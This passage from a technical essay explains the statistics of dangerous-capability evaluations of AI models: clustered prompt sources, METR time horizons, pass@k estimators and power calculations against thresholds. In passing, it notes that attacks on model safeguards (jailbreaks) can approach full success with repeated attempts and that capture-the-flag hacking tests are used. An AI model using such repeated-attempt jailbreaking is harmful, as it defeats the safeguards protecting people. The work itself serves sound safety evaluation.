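| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that treated problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though the true spread more than tripled. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success rates, so a second variant of the same template added little information.

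Alternatively, Qiu estimates the correlation ρ_S from other data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (q − 1)ρ_S), where q is the number of problems per template. A pilot on 15 of the original questions, which Qiu kept out of the simulated evaluations, gave a median ρ_S of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the factor is 2.77, which raises the ordinary standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage in the three designs with repeated templates.

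Qiu gives a planning example in which a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Of the four designs, 50 × 2 (50 templates with 2 problems each) meets this target with the fewest templates. If the team had only 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation by just 2%.

### Software tasks from a few repositories

Qiu's other main test used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software tasks come from 12 code repositories. Developers of earlier AI systems have published their results for each task, so the pilot data cost nothing. Qiu used the results from 129 submissions, estimating the variances from 10 and checking the predictions on the other 119. Each simulated evaluation had 40 tasks and one attempt per task.

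| Repositories × tasks per repository | Predicted standard deviation, relative to 40 random tasks | Measured | Coverage, resampling whole repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0% |

Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than variants of the same template. For the median submission, only about 3% of the variance was between repositories, and much of that reflected differences in difficulty. Still, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 random ones. Ordinary confidence intervals had 95% coverage for random tasks but only 83% for tasks from a single repository. Widening the intervals with the pilot estimate brought coverage to 94–95%.

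Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the full 500 tasks. A wider interval does not remove this bias, but reweighting the results by task difficulty removed most of it.

The predictions for SWE-bench depend on a finite-population correction. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them leaves little room for sampling variation, and Qiu multiplies the between-source term by 1 − 8/10. Predictions without such corrections were 25% to 35% too high on SWE-bench. On GSM-Symbolic they were 13% to 21% too low, because the 100-template baseline design already included much of the pool.

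The correction is right for Qiu's target, which is the score over a known pool of tasks. A threshold judgement normally needs an interval for the population score, and that interval should leave the correction out, as Qiu's widening factor does.

### Why a few sources are not enough

If every prompt comes from one source, every replicate of a source-level bootstrap is identical and the interval has zero width, which explains the 0% coverage for SWE-bench. With two sources of equal size, a replicate can contain the first source twice, the second twice, or one of each. A percentile interval then runs from one source's average to the other's, and it contains the true score only if one average is above that score and the other is below it. This happens about half the time, which explains the 53% coverage.

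With two sources, the t distribution gives a valid interval, but it is too wide to be useful. The multiplier is 12.7, so with the running example's variances and 50 prompts from each source, the half-width would typically exceed 100 points. With ten sources, the multiplier falls to 2.26 and the half-width to 16.4 points, which is wide but meaningful. Qiu's ten-template design did worse than this suggests because the bootstrap used only three or four templates at each difficulty level.

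When an evaluation has between two and ten sources, its own results provide little information about how much sources differ, and with one source they provide none. Evaluators have to get that variance from earlier results or from a separate pilot with enough sources of its own. On GSM-Symbolic, predictions from six original questions had errors between −38% and +20%, while predictions from 15 questions had errors between −11% and +16%. Qiu's 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worth running only if the estimate is used for several evaluations. On SWE-bench, using three earlier submissions worked almost as well as using ten.

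Borrowing the variance assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. This is a concern in dangerous-capability testing, where evaluators are looking for a model that differs from its predecessors. Across the SWE-bench submissions, the middle 90% of correlations ran from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, the correct widening factor would range from 1.06 to 1.55. Qiu suggests planning with the pilot value and re-estimating the correlation from the new results, though re-estimating helps only if the new evaluation has enough sources.

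### Deciding what counts as a source

Almost any grouping that explains some variance will seem to justify a correction. Qiu demonstrated this on MATH-500, a mathematics test with no source labels, by treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as sources. When each simulated test drew only 12 of the combinations, the widening factor raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The low coverage came from the changing mix, which evaluators can prevent by fixing the mix in advance.

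*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into its 14 subjects. For differences between closely ranked models, the median correlation within subjects was only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, that still gives a median design effect of 1.88, and for one pair of models it reached 31.5. These corrections make sense if the 14 subjects are a sample from many possible subjects, but they are too large if every future version of the test would cover the same 14.

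Evaluators who divide data into a pilot and a test also need to keep all prompts from the same source in one or the other. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates within each difficulty level, and later found that most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared in the test data, through a template at another level. Splitting by original question hardly changed the results for the average success rate, but it did change them for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds.

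### The correction fails for pass@16

Drawing problems from fewer templates also makes pass@16 less precise. On GSM-Symbolic, the standard deviation of pass@16 rose from 2.3 points with 100 templates to 5.7 with ten. The widened intervals had only 85% coverage for pass@16 with 20 templates and 76% with ten, compared with at least 93% for the average success rate.

Qiu offers two possible explanations but could not fully separate them. The first is that the pilot was too small to give a stable estimate of the correlation. It had only four problems per template, and the 16 attempts at each problem yield only one yes-or-no result for pass@16, so the estimate ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 between splits. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%. The second is that the simple widening factor may omit features of the sampling design that matter more for pass@16, but Qiu had no more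 detailed prediction to test this. Until someone validates a better correction, Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a bootstrap with three levels for its best-known measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. They fit the curve

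success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The tasks belong to families. One family, for example, consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes. Because results within a family are correlated, each task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. The 95% interval comes from 10,000 replicates, each built in four steps:

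1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record h.

Like two-stage resampling of prompts and attempts, this scheme counts some of the lower-level variation twice, so the interval tends to be slightly too wide. Resampling families at the top level is the important part, because the interval then accounts for the chance that a new suite would contain different kinds of task.

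The resulting intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and published new estimates next to the old ones:

| Model | Old suite: horizon and 95% interval, in minutes | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Even on the new suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12. If a danger threshold were set at a horizon of 8 hours, METR could not tell whether this model had reached it.

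The interval is wide because few tasks have much effect on the estimate. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, notes that the estimate depends mainly on tasks of a length at which the model succeeds about half the time. Hundreds of short tasks that a strong model nearly always solves add little information about that length. The old suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the new one has 31. This increase is the main reason the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The upper end is still further from the estimate than the lower end because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where the model would start to fail consistently.

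More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That pattern implies an intraclass correlation of at least about two thirds, the value in the running example.

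### How far METR trusts its own figures

In a later note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that "Time horizon is not precise" and that they had no idea whether the true time horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models share the same tasks. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than any single estimate. On the original suite, they estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval of only 166 to 240 days.

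In March 2026, METR examined how much the estimates depend on its analysis choices, after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve for success against task length | down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only | down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
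| Correction for errors in the human times | down perhaps 30%, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10% to 15% |

The choice of curve matters because a few failures on easy tasks can distort the fit. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect success, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the better results because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures.

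These alternatives mostly stay inside the published intervals, and METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the intervals leave out substantial errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length fall within a factor of four of the true value. When it enlarged the suite, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

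The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 also suggests that the bootstrap misses a level of grouping. The drop came almost entirely from five public machine-learning tasks in a collection called RE-Bench. METR notes that they all involve optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 seems especially good, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The task names suggest that METR counts each of the five as a separate family. If so, the bootstrap treats them as independent although they share a source and a type of skill, and the published interval is somewhat too narrow for that reason.

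Outside analysts have questioned the curve itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible model. In this refit, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forum post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and finds that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's alternative curves, by contrast, raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. These estimates disagree so much that the assumed model matters more than the number of attempts or replicates.

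By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How much such additions improve precision depends on whether they share a source, because twenty variants of one long task would narrow the uncertainty interval far less than twenty unrelated tasks.

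## Scores that count any success in several attempts

Nearly all the intervals so far are for the average success rate of a single attempt. Many dangerous-capability tests instead report pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. If the model has success rate p on a prompt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the prompt's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% success rate on every prompt has a pass@12 of 72%.

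### When one success is enough

The case for pass@k is that an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 10% of the time can be enough for someone who wants to break into a server, if repeating the attempt is easy. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that attacks on a model's safeguards often fail on a single attempt but can approach a 100% success rate with enough attempts.

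This reasoning holds only if the attacker can recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, success is obvious because the model has to exploit software to obtain a secret string, the flag. But if a model produces twelve laboratory protocols and only one works, the attacker may need weeks and scarce materials to test each one. An attacker who can test only one, and picks it at random, has a success rate equal to pass@1. Kazdan and colleagues limit their method to tasks with verifiable outcomes. For other tasks, they point to methods such as majority voting, which helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

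Pass@k assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so it can overstate the danger when a failed intrusion alerts the defenders and makes later attempts harder. It can also understate the danger if the attacker learns from failures.

### An unbiased estimate from m attempts

Suppose c of the m attempts at a prompt succeed. The standard estimator of the prompt's pass@k comes from looking at every possible set of k attempts among the m. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof along these lines:

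1. Any k of the m attempts are k independent attempts, so they include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.
2. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k attempts from m. The share of these sets that include a success therefore also has an expected value of 1 − (1 − p)^k.
3. A set with no success consists entirely of failures. There are m − c failures, so C(m − c, k) sets have no success.

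The estimate is therefore

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

and it equals 1 if there are fewer than k failures. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over prompts. No unbiased estimator exists when m is smaller than k.

A simpler formula replaces p with the observed share of successes, c/m, giving 1 − (1 − c/m)^k. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

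### Sixteen attempts and pass@12

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on over 100 capture-the-flag challenges, with 16 attempts at each, and reported pass@12. The o3 model solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. (The system card describes the metric as taken "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the best of several sets of 16, the selection would raise the score further.)

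| Successes in 16 attempts | Unbiased estimate of pass@12 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.989 |

With one success in 16 attempts, the estimate is the chance that a random set of 12 of those attempts includes it, 12/16 = 0.75. One lucky success on a prompt that the model otherwise always fails therefore adds 0.75 percentage points to the score on a 100-prompt test, but only 0.06 points to the average success rate.

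A model with a true success rate of 1/16 has a pass@12 of 0.539. The unbiased estimate for such a model can be 0.75, which is too high, but it is 0 in the 36% of evaluations with no successes. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the unbiased estimates equal exactly 0.539, while the plug-in estimates average 0.425.

The problem with the plug-in formula in this example is its bias of 11 points, which does not shrink when evaluators average over more prompts. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, rejects the formula because of "excessive variance", but here the formula varies less than the alternative, with a standard deviation of 34 points compared with 41.

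A model that scores zero may still have a substantial chance of succeeding within several attempts. OpenAI also ran the models in a simulated network of an online retailer, 30 times in each configuration, and no model succeeded without being given partial solution code. By the rule for all-failed attempts, 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% in that scenario, and so with a pass@12 of up to 70%.

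### Redrawing attempts pulls the score down

Resampling a prompt's attempts with replacement tends to lower its pass@k estimate. In the bootstrap, the observed share of successes, c/m, serves as the true success rate. The estimator is unbiased for whatever rate generates the attempts, so its average over the replicates is the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/m)^k. For a prompt with one success in 16 attempts and k = 12, 36% of the replicates contain no success, and the average is 0.54, compared with an estimate of 0.75 from the original data. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same point about the probability that all k attempts succeed, where the plug-in estimate amounts to drawing attempts with replacement and is biased upward.

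The shift can be larger than the interval. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 prompts on all 16 attempts, solves another 30 exactly once, and never solves the other 50. The estimated pass@12 is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 42.5%.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Average of the replicates | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | 36.2% | 31.8% to 40.6% |
| Prompts, then attempts | 36.2% | 27.3% to 45.1% |
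| Whole prompts | 42.5% | 34.0% to 51.0% |

Redrawing only the attempts gives an interval entirely below the observed score. With a threshold of 45%, an evaluator relying on this interval would rule out a capability that is still consistent with the data. The basic interval, which reflects the replicates around the observed score, runs from 44.4% to 53.2%. It is too high because it corrects for a bias that the estimator does not have.

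To avoid the problem, the analyst computes each prompt's estimate once, from the real attempts, and then resamples the prompts, keeping those estimates. Every prompt is equally likely to be drawn, so the replicates average exactly 42.5%. The formula √(V/n) still applies, with V as the variance of the n estimates. For the fixed-set score, the analyst can take the standard error from the redrawn attempts, here 2.2 points, and centre the interval on 42.5%.

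OpenAI describes its attempt-level bootstrap as a method for pass@1, where the estimate is a plain average and no shift occurs. The card gives no method for a pass@12 interval.

### What a larger k does to the variance

Hariri and colleagues criticised pass@k partly because its variance had no closed formula, but Milletarì and Kundu derive one for the part that comes from the luck of the attempts. With q = 1 − p, the variance of one prompt's estimate is

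Σ w_r (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k,

where w_r = C(k, r) C(m − k, k − r)/C(m, k) is the probability that two random sets of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Sets with no attempt in common are independent and add nothing. For k = 1, the formula reduces to the familiar p(1 − p)/m. For k = m, as Kazdan and colleagues also show, it is q^m(1 − q^m), the variance of a single yes-or-no result. All m attempts then produce only one observation.

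A larger k turns the 32 even-chance prompts of the running example into near-certain successes, which pushes the prompts further apart:

| k (with m = 10) | Score | Between-prompt variance | Half-width, 100 prompts | Prompts for a half-width of 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.160 | 8.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.190 | 8.7 | 118 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.238 | 9.6 | 143 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.246 | 9.7 | 147 |

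So pass@10 needs almost 50% more prompts than pass@1 for the same precision. When scores are high, increasing k can instead reduce the number of prompts needed. The between-prompt variance cannot exceed S(1 − S), where S is the pass@k score, and this limit shrinks as S approaches 100%. In Qiu's mathematics tests, which used five problems from each of 20 templates, the standard deviation of the score fell from 6.6 points at pass@1 to 5.4 at pass@4 and 3.9 at pass@16.

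The choice of k can also hide a difference between models. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 simulated business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the interval for the overall difference included zero, and at pass@20 the two models were almost indistinguishable. Training had mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. An evaluation that reported only pass@20 would miss this improvement, which matters when an attacker gets only one chance.

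### Why m should be well above k

Hariri and colleagues warn that pass@k is especially noisy when k is close to the number of attempts. The variance formula shows how noisy it can get. For pass@12, the worst case is a success rate of about 5%:

| Attempts per prompt | Largest standard error for one prompt, in points | Half-width if all 100 prompts are like this, fixed-set score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 9.8 |
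| 16 | 41 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 33 | 6.4 |
| 48 | 22 | 4.4 |

*QuestA* uses at least 2k attempts per problem to estimate pass@k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, treats 2k to 4k as sufficient and calculates worst-case margins of 1.4 and 2.0 points on a set of 974 programming problems. With 100 problems, those margins would be about three times as wide. Under the 2k-to-4k rule, pass@12 needs 24 to 48 attempts per problem, compared with OpenAI's 16.

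The extra attempts are most useful on hard tests, where many prompts have success rates of a few percent. They would hardly matter in the running example, because 16 attempts are already enough to tell whether a prompt's pass@12 is near 0 or near 1.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the attempts made

An attacker may be able to make 1,000 attempts when the evaluators could make only 16. To predict pass@1000, Kazdan and colleagues average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the success rates p in a fitted beta-binomial model. They also give more attempts to the prompts with the fewest successes, because success rates near zero determine pass@k when k is large. They tested the method on programming, mathematics and jailbreaking prompts that each had 10,000 attempts available. Its predictions for k up to 1,000 were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which often predicted pass rates above 100%.

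The method can be very accurate when its assumptions hold. In one simulation with 64 problems and an average of four attempts at each, the typical error at pass@1000 was about 0.4 points with equal allocation and 0.2 with adaptive allocation. But the simulated success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution, as the method assumes. When half the simulated problems were impossible, equal allocation overestimated pass@1000 because the method could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Shifting attempts to the hard problems reduced this error quickly.

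Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that the assumed distribution supplies information that the data generally lack. For example, a model might score 40% with one attempt per prompt. If it always solves 40% of the prompts and never solves the rest, pass@2 is also 40%. If it has a 40% chance on every prompt, pass@2 is 64%. One attempt per prompt can't distinguish these cases, even with a million prompts. In general, if p is the chance of solving a given prompt in one attempt, m attempts per prompt reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m, while pass@k depends on powers up to p^k. When k is larger than m, adding prompts makes the known averages more precise but doesn't reveal the missing ones.

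Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty on public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem if the number of problems were unlimited:

| Problems and model | pass@1000 in the full data | Possible range, 16 attempts | Possible range, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
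| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming), Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

For CodeContests, a threshold of 45% would fall inside the range estimated from 16 attempts, although the true value is far below 45%. The ranges estimated from 64 attempts are encouraging, but they leave out the uncertainty from having only 127 to 140 problems. Singh and Singh chose the four cases deliberately and do not claim they are typical.

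Beta-binomial forecasts from 64 attempts were too low in three of the four cases, by about 1 to 4 points of pass@1000. Low forecasts are dangerous when an evaluation is meant to rule out a capability. For CodeContests, the size of the error depends on how one treats the 87 problems with no success in 10,000 attempts. For GSM8K, the forecast put the remaining failure rate about 200 times too low, because a beta distribution does not fit one very hard problem among many easy ones. This error was only 0.2 points of pass@1000 and would matter little for most thresholds.

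An interval for pass@k can be computed without assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across prompts, but it is wide. Let a and b be the lower and upper ends of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts with no success in m attempts. Singh and Singh prove that, for any k of at least m, the interval from 1 − b to 1 − a^(k/m) contains the population's pass@k at least 95% of the time. In the running example, about 44 of the 100 prompts have no success in ten attempts, so a is 34% and b is 54%. The interval is 46% to 88% for pass@20 and 46% to nearly 100% for pass@1000. The true value is 56% in both cases.

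## From threshold to number of prompts

A confidence interval becomes a verdict once evaluators decide how to compare it with the threshold, T. The usual rule has three outcomes:

- If the whole interval lies below T, the evaluation rules the capability out.
- If the whole interval lies above T, the evaluation rules the capability in.
- If the interval contains T, the evaluation is undecided.

The running example is undecided. Its score is five points below the threshold of 45%, but its interval runs from 32.0% to 48.0%.

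If a model's true score is exactly T, a 95% interval falls entirely below T in 2.5% of evaluations and entirely above it in another 2.5%. Models with higher true scores are less likely to get such a low interval by chance. The rule therefore clears a model at or above the threshold at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the number of prompts, provided the interval has correct coverage. More prompts mainly reduce the share of undecided results. The table uses the running example's variances and 10 attempts per prompt:

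| True score | 100 prompts: ruled out | Undecided | Ruled in | 528 prompts: ruled out | Undecided | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 23% | 77% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 45% | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If the model's true score is 40%, an evaluation with 100 prompts had only a 23% chance of ruling the capability out, so the undecided result was likely.

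### What to do with an undecided result

The burden of proof determines which end of the interval matters. A developer who must show that its model lacks the capability needs the upper end to be below the threshold, and an undecided result has the same consequences as a crossed threshold. If restricting the model instead requires someone to show that it has the capability, the lower end must be above the threshold, and an undecided result leaves the model unrestricted.

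The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and to proceeding with a general-purpose AI model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. That determination must include a safety margin for uncertainties in the assessment, such as a test that fails to bring out the model's full ability. Neither commitment sets a confidence level, so each company still has to choose its own.

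Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting thresholds with adequate margins of safety and want developers and regulators to err on the side of safety when data are limited. This supports treating an undecided result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its ASL-3 threshold.

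Incentives are another reason to count undecided results as crossings. Suppose undecided results counted as safe, and a developer tested a model with a true score of 50% on only 25 prompts. The evaluation would fail to rule in the capability more than nine times out of ten, and the developer could then release the model without restrictions. With 528 prompts, it would fail only a fifth of the time, so the developer could improve its chances of an unrestricted release by using fewer prompts. If undecided results count as crossings, a developer with a safe model has a reason to use more prompts.

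The main objection to this rule is that the effective threshold depends on the size of the test. To count as below a 45% threshold, a model must score below 41.5% with 528 prompts, below 37.0% with 100, and below about 28% with 25. With a small test, the rule would restrict many models well short of the danger level. If almost every model fails, failing also does little to show which models need safeguards.

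The objection seems to support larger tests more than releasing models after inconclusive ones. When a missed capability could cause severe harm, it makes sense to apply safeguards first and lift them if further testing rules the capability out. But evaluators should calculate beforehand how often a safe model would fail the test. If it would nearly always fail, the test is too small to inform the decision to restrict the model.

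### One-sided and two-sided intervals

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If only the upper end affects the decision, evaluators can use a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% at that end. This bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the score instead of 1.96. In the running example, it is 46.7%, compared with 48.0% for the upper end of the two-sided interval, so evaluators still can't rule out the capability.

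Kaur calculates that, when comparing two models, detecting a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test.

The 21% reduction in prompts comes entirely from accepting twice the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A one-sided 97.5% bound is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, so it needs the same number of prompts. Evaluators should therefore choose the bound based on the error rate they can tolerate. If they might also want to rule a capability in, and want a 5% error rate at each end, they should use a two-sided 90% interval.

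They also need to make this choice before they see the results. If the two-sided interval just includes T, switching to the one-sided bound may produce the desired verdict, but it raises the error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends writing down the threshold before the results arrive, so that the observed score can't influence what counts as a success.

### Two formulas for the number of prompts

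The simpler way to plan an evaluation is to choose a half-width, w. The half-width of an interval for the population score is z√((σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Setting this equal to w and solving for n gives

n = z²(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/w².

For a half-width of 5 points in the running example, n = 1.96² × 0.168/0.05² = 258.1, so evaluators need 259 prompts.

An evaluation with 259 prompts gives an interval with a half-width of 5 points. If the true score is 40% and the threshold is 45%, this evaluation has only about an even chance of ruling the capability out. The interval is centred on the observed score, which is above the true score about half the time, and whenever it is, the upper end of the interval is above 45%.

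To do better than even, evaluators have to plan for power, the probability of reaching the correct verdict when the true score is a margin δ away from the threshold. For a true score of T − δ, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write SE for the standard error of the score. The evaluation rules the capability out if the observed score plus z_α × SE is below T, so the observed score must be below T − z_α × SE. The critical value z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.
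2. Over repeated evaluations, the observed score follows a bell curve centred on T − δ with standard deviation SE.
3. For 80% of that curve to lie below the cutoff, the cutoff must be 0.84 standard deviations above the centre. Calling this number z_β, the condition is T − z_α × SE = T − δ + z_β × SE.
4. T cancels, which leaves δ = (z_α + z_β) × SE. Substituting the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives the result.

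The number of prompts is therefore

n = (z_α + z_β)²(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/δ².

With δ = 5 points and 80% power, this is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.168/0.05², or 528 prompts with unrounded critical values and the result rounded up. For 90% power, z_β = 1.28 and the number rises to 707. For 50% power, z_β = 0, which gives the half-width formula with δ in place of w. With the one-sided 95% bound, 80% power requires 416 prompts. The same formula works for a true score above the threshold, with the lower end of the interval in place of the upper.

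Evaluators with a fixed set of prompts can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest margin that gives 80% power. With 100 prompts, that margin is 2.80 × 4.1 = 11.5 points, so the evaluation can reliably clear only models with true scores of about 33.5% or lower.

When an evaluation has low power, conclusive results tend to exaggerate the distance from the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this point about differences between systems, and it also applies to thresholds. With 100 prompts and a true score of 40%, the capability is ruled out only when the observed score falls below 37.0%. Scores in those evaluations would average about 34.6%, making the model look more than twice as far from the threshold as it is.

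### How attempts and margins change the number

The table gives the number of prompts for 80% power with a two-sided 95% interval and the running example's variances:

| Attempts per prompt | Margin of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,710 | 754 | 189 | 48 |
| 2 | 3,925 | 628 | 157 | 40 |
| 5 | 3,454 | 553 | 139 | 35 |
| 10 | 3,297 | 528 | 132 | 33 |
| unlimited | 3,140 | 503 | 126 | 32 |

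Going from one attempt per prompt to unlimited attempts reduces the number of prompts needed by a third. Doubling the margin δ reduces it by three quarters, because δ is squared in the formula. The running example's 100 prompts are too few to resolve a 5-point margin, or even a 10-point one, however many times each prompt is sampled.

The figures in the last column are less exact than the others. With about 30 prompts, evaluators should use the larger multiplier from the t distribution, which adds roughly two prompts. However, a true score of 25% would have smaller variances than a score of 40%, which would reduce the number of prompts needed.

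Treating repeated attempts as independent when planning an evaluation makes the test much too small. An analyst who does this would calculate that 80% power needs 754 attempts, and might collect them as 76 prompts with 10 attempts each. Analysed correctly, that evaluation has a power of about 18%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of whether chatbots flatter users more in some interfaces than in others, also began by assuming independence, and calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition. The assumption was probably harmless there, because the study used 1,000 different prompts for each benchmark subset and accounted for repeated answers in the analysis. If it had reached 796 by repeating 80 prompts ten times, it would have had less power than planned.

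Prompts that share a source further raise the number of prompts needed. With five prompts per source and a quarter of the between-prompt variance lying between sources, the design effect was 1.95. This raises the number needed from 528 to 1,030, drawn from 206 sources.

### Choosing the variances before any data exist

The formulas need σ_b² and σ_w², which evaluators don't know before they run the test. For success-or-failure results, the two variances add up to s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25 and reaches that maximum at a score of 50%. Using 0.25 for the whole bracket in the formula gives 785 prompts for a 5-point margin and 80% power. That is enough for any score, any split between the two variances and any number of attempts.

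Evaluators can often use fewer prompts if they base the calculation on the score at which they want the stated power. At 40%, the product is 0.24 and the number of prompts required falls to 754. The reduction is much larger for a threshold near 0% or 100%, but the bell-curve approximation is poor there. If evaluators expect no successes at all, they need the exact calculation described earlier.

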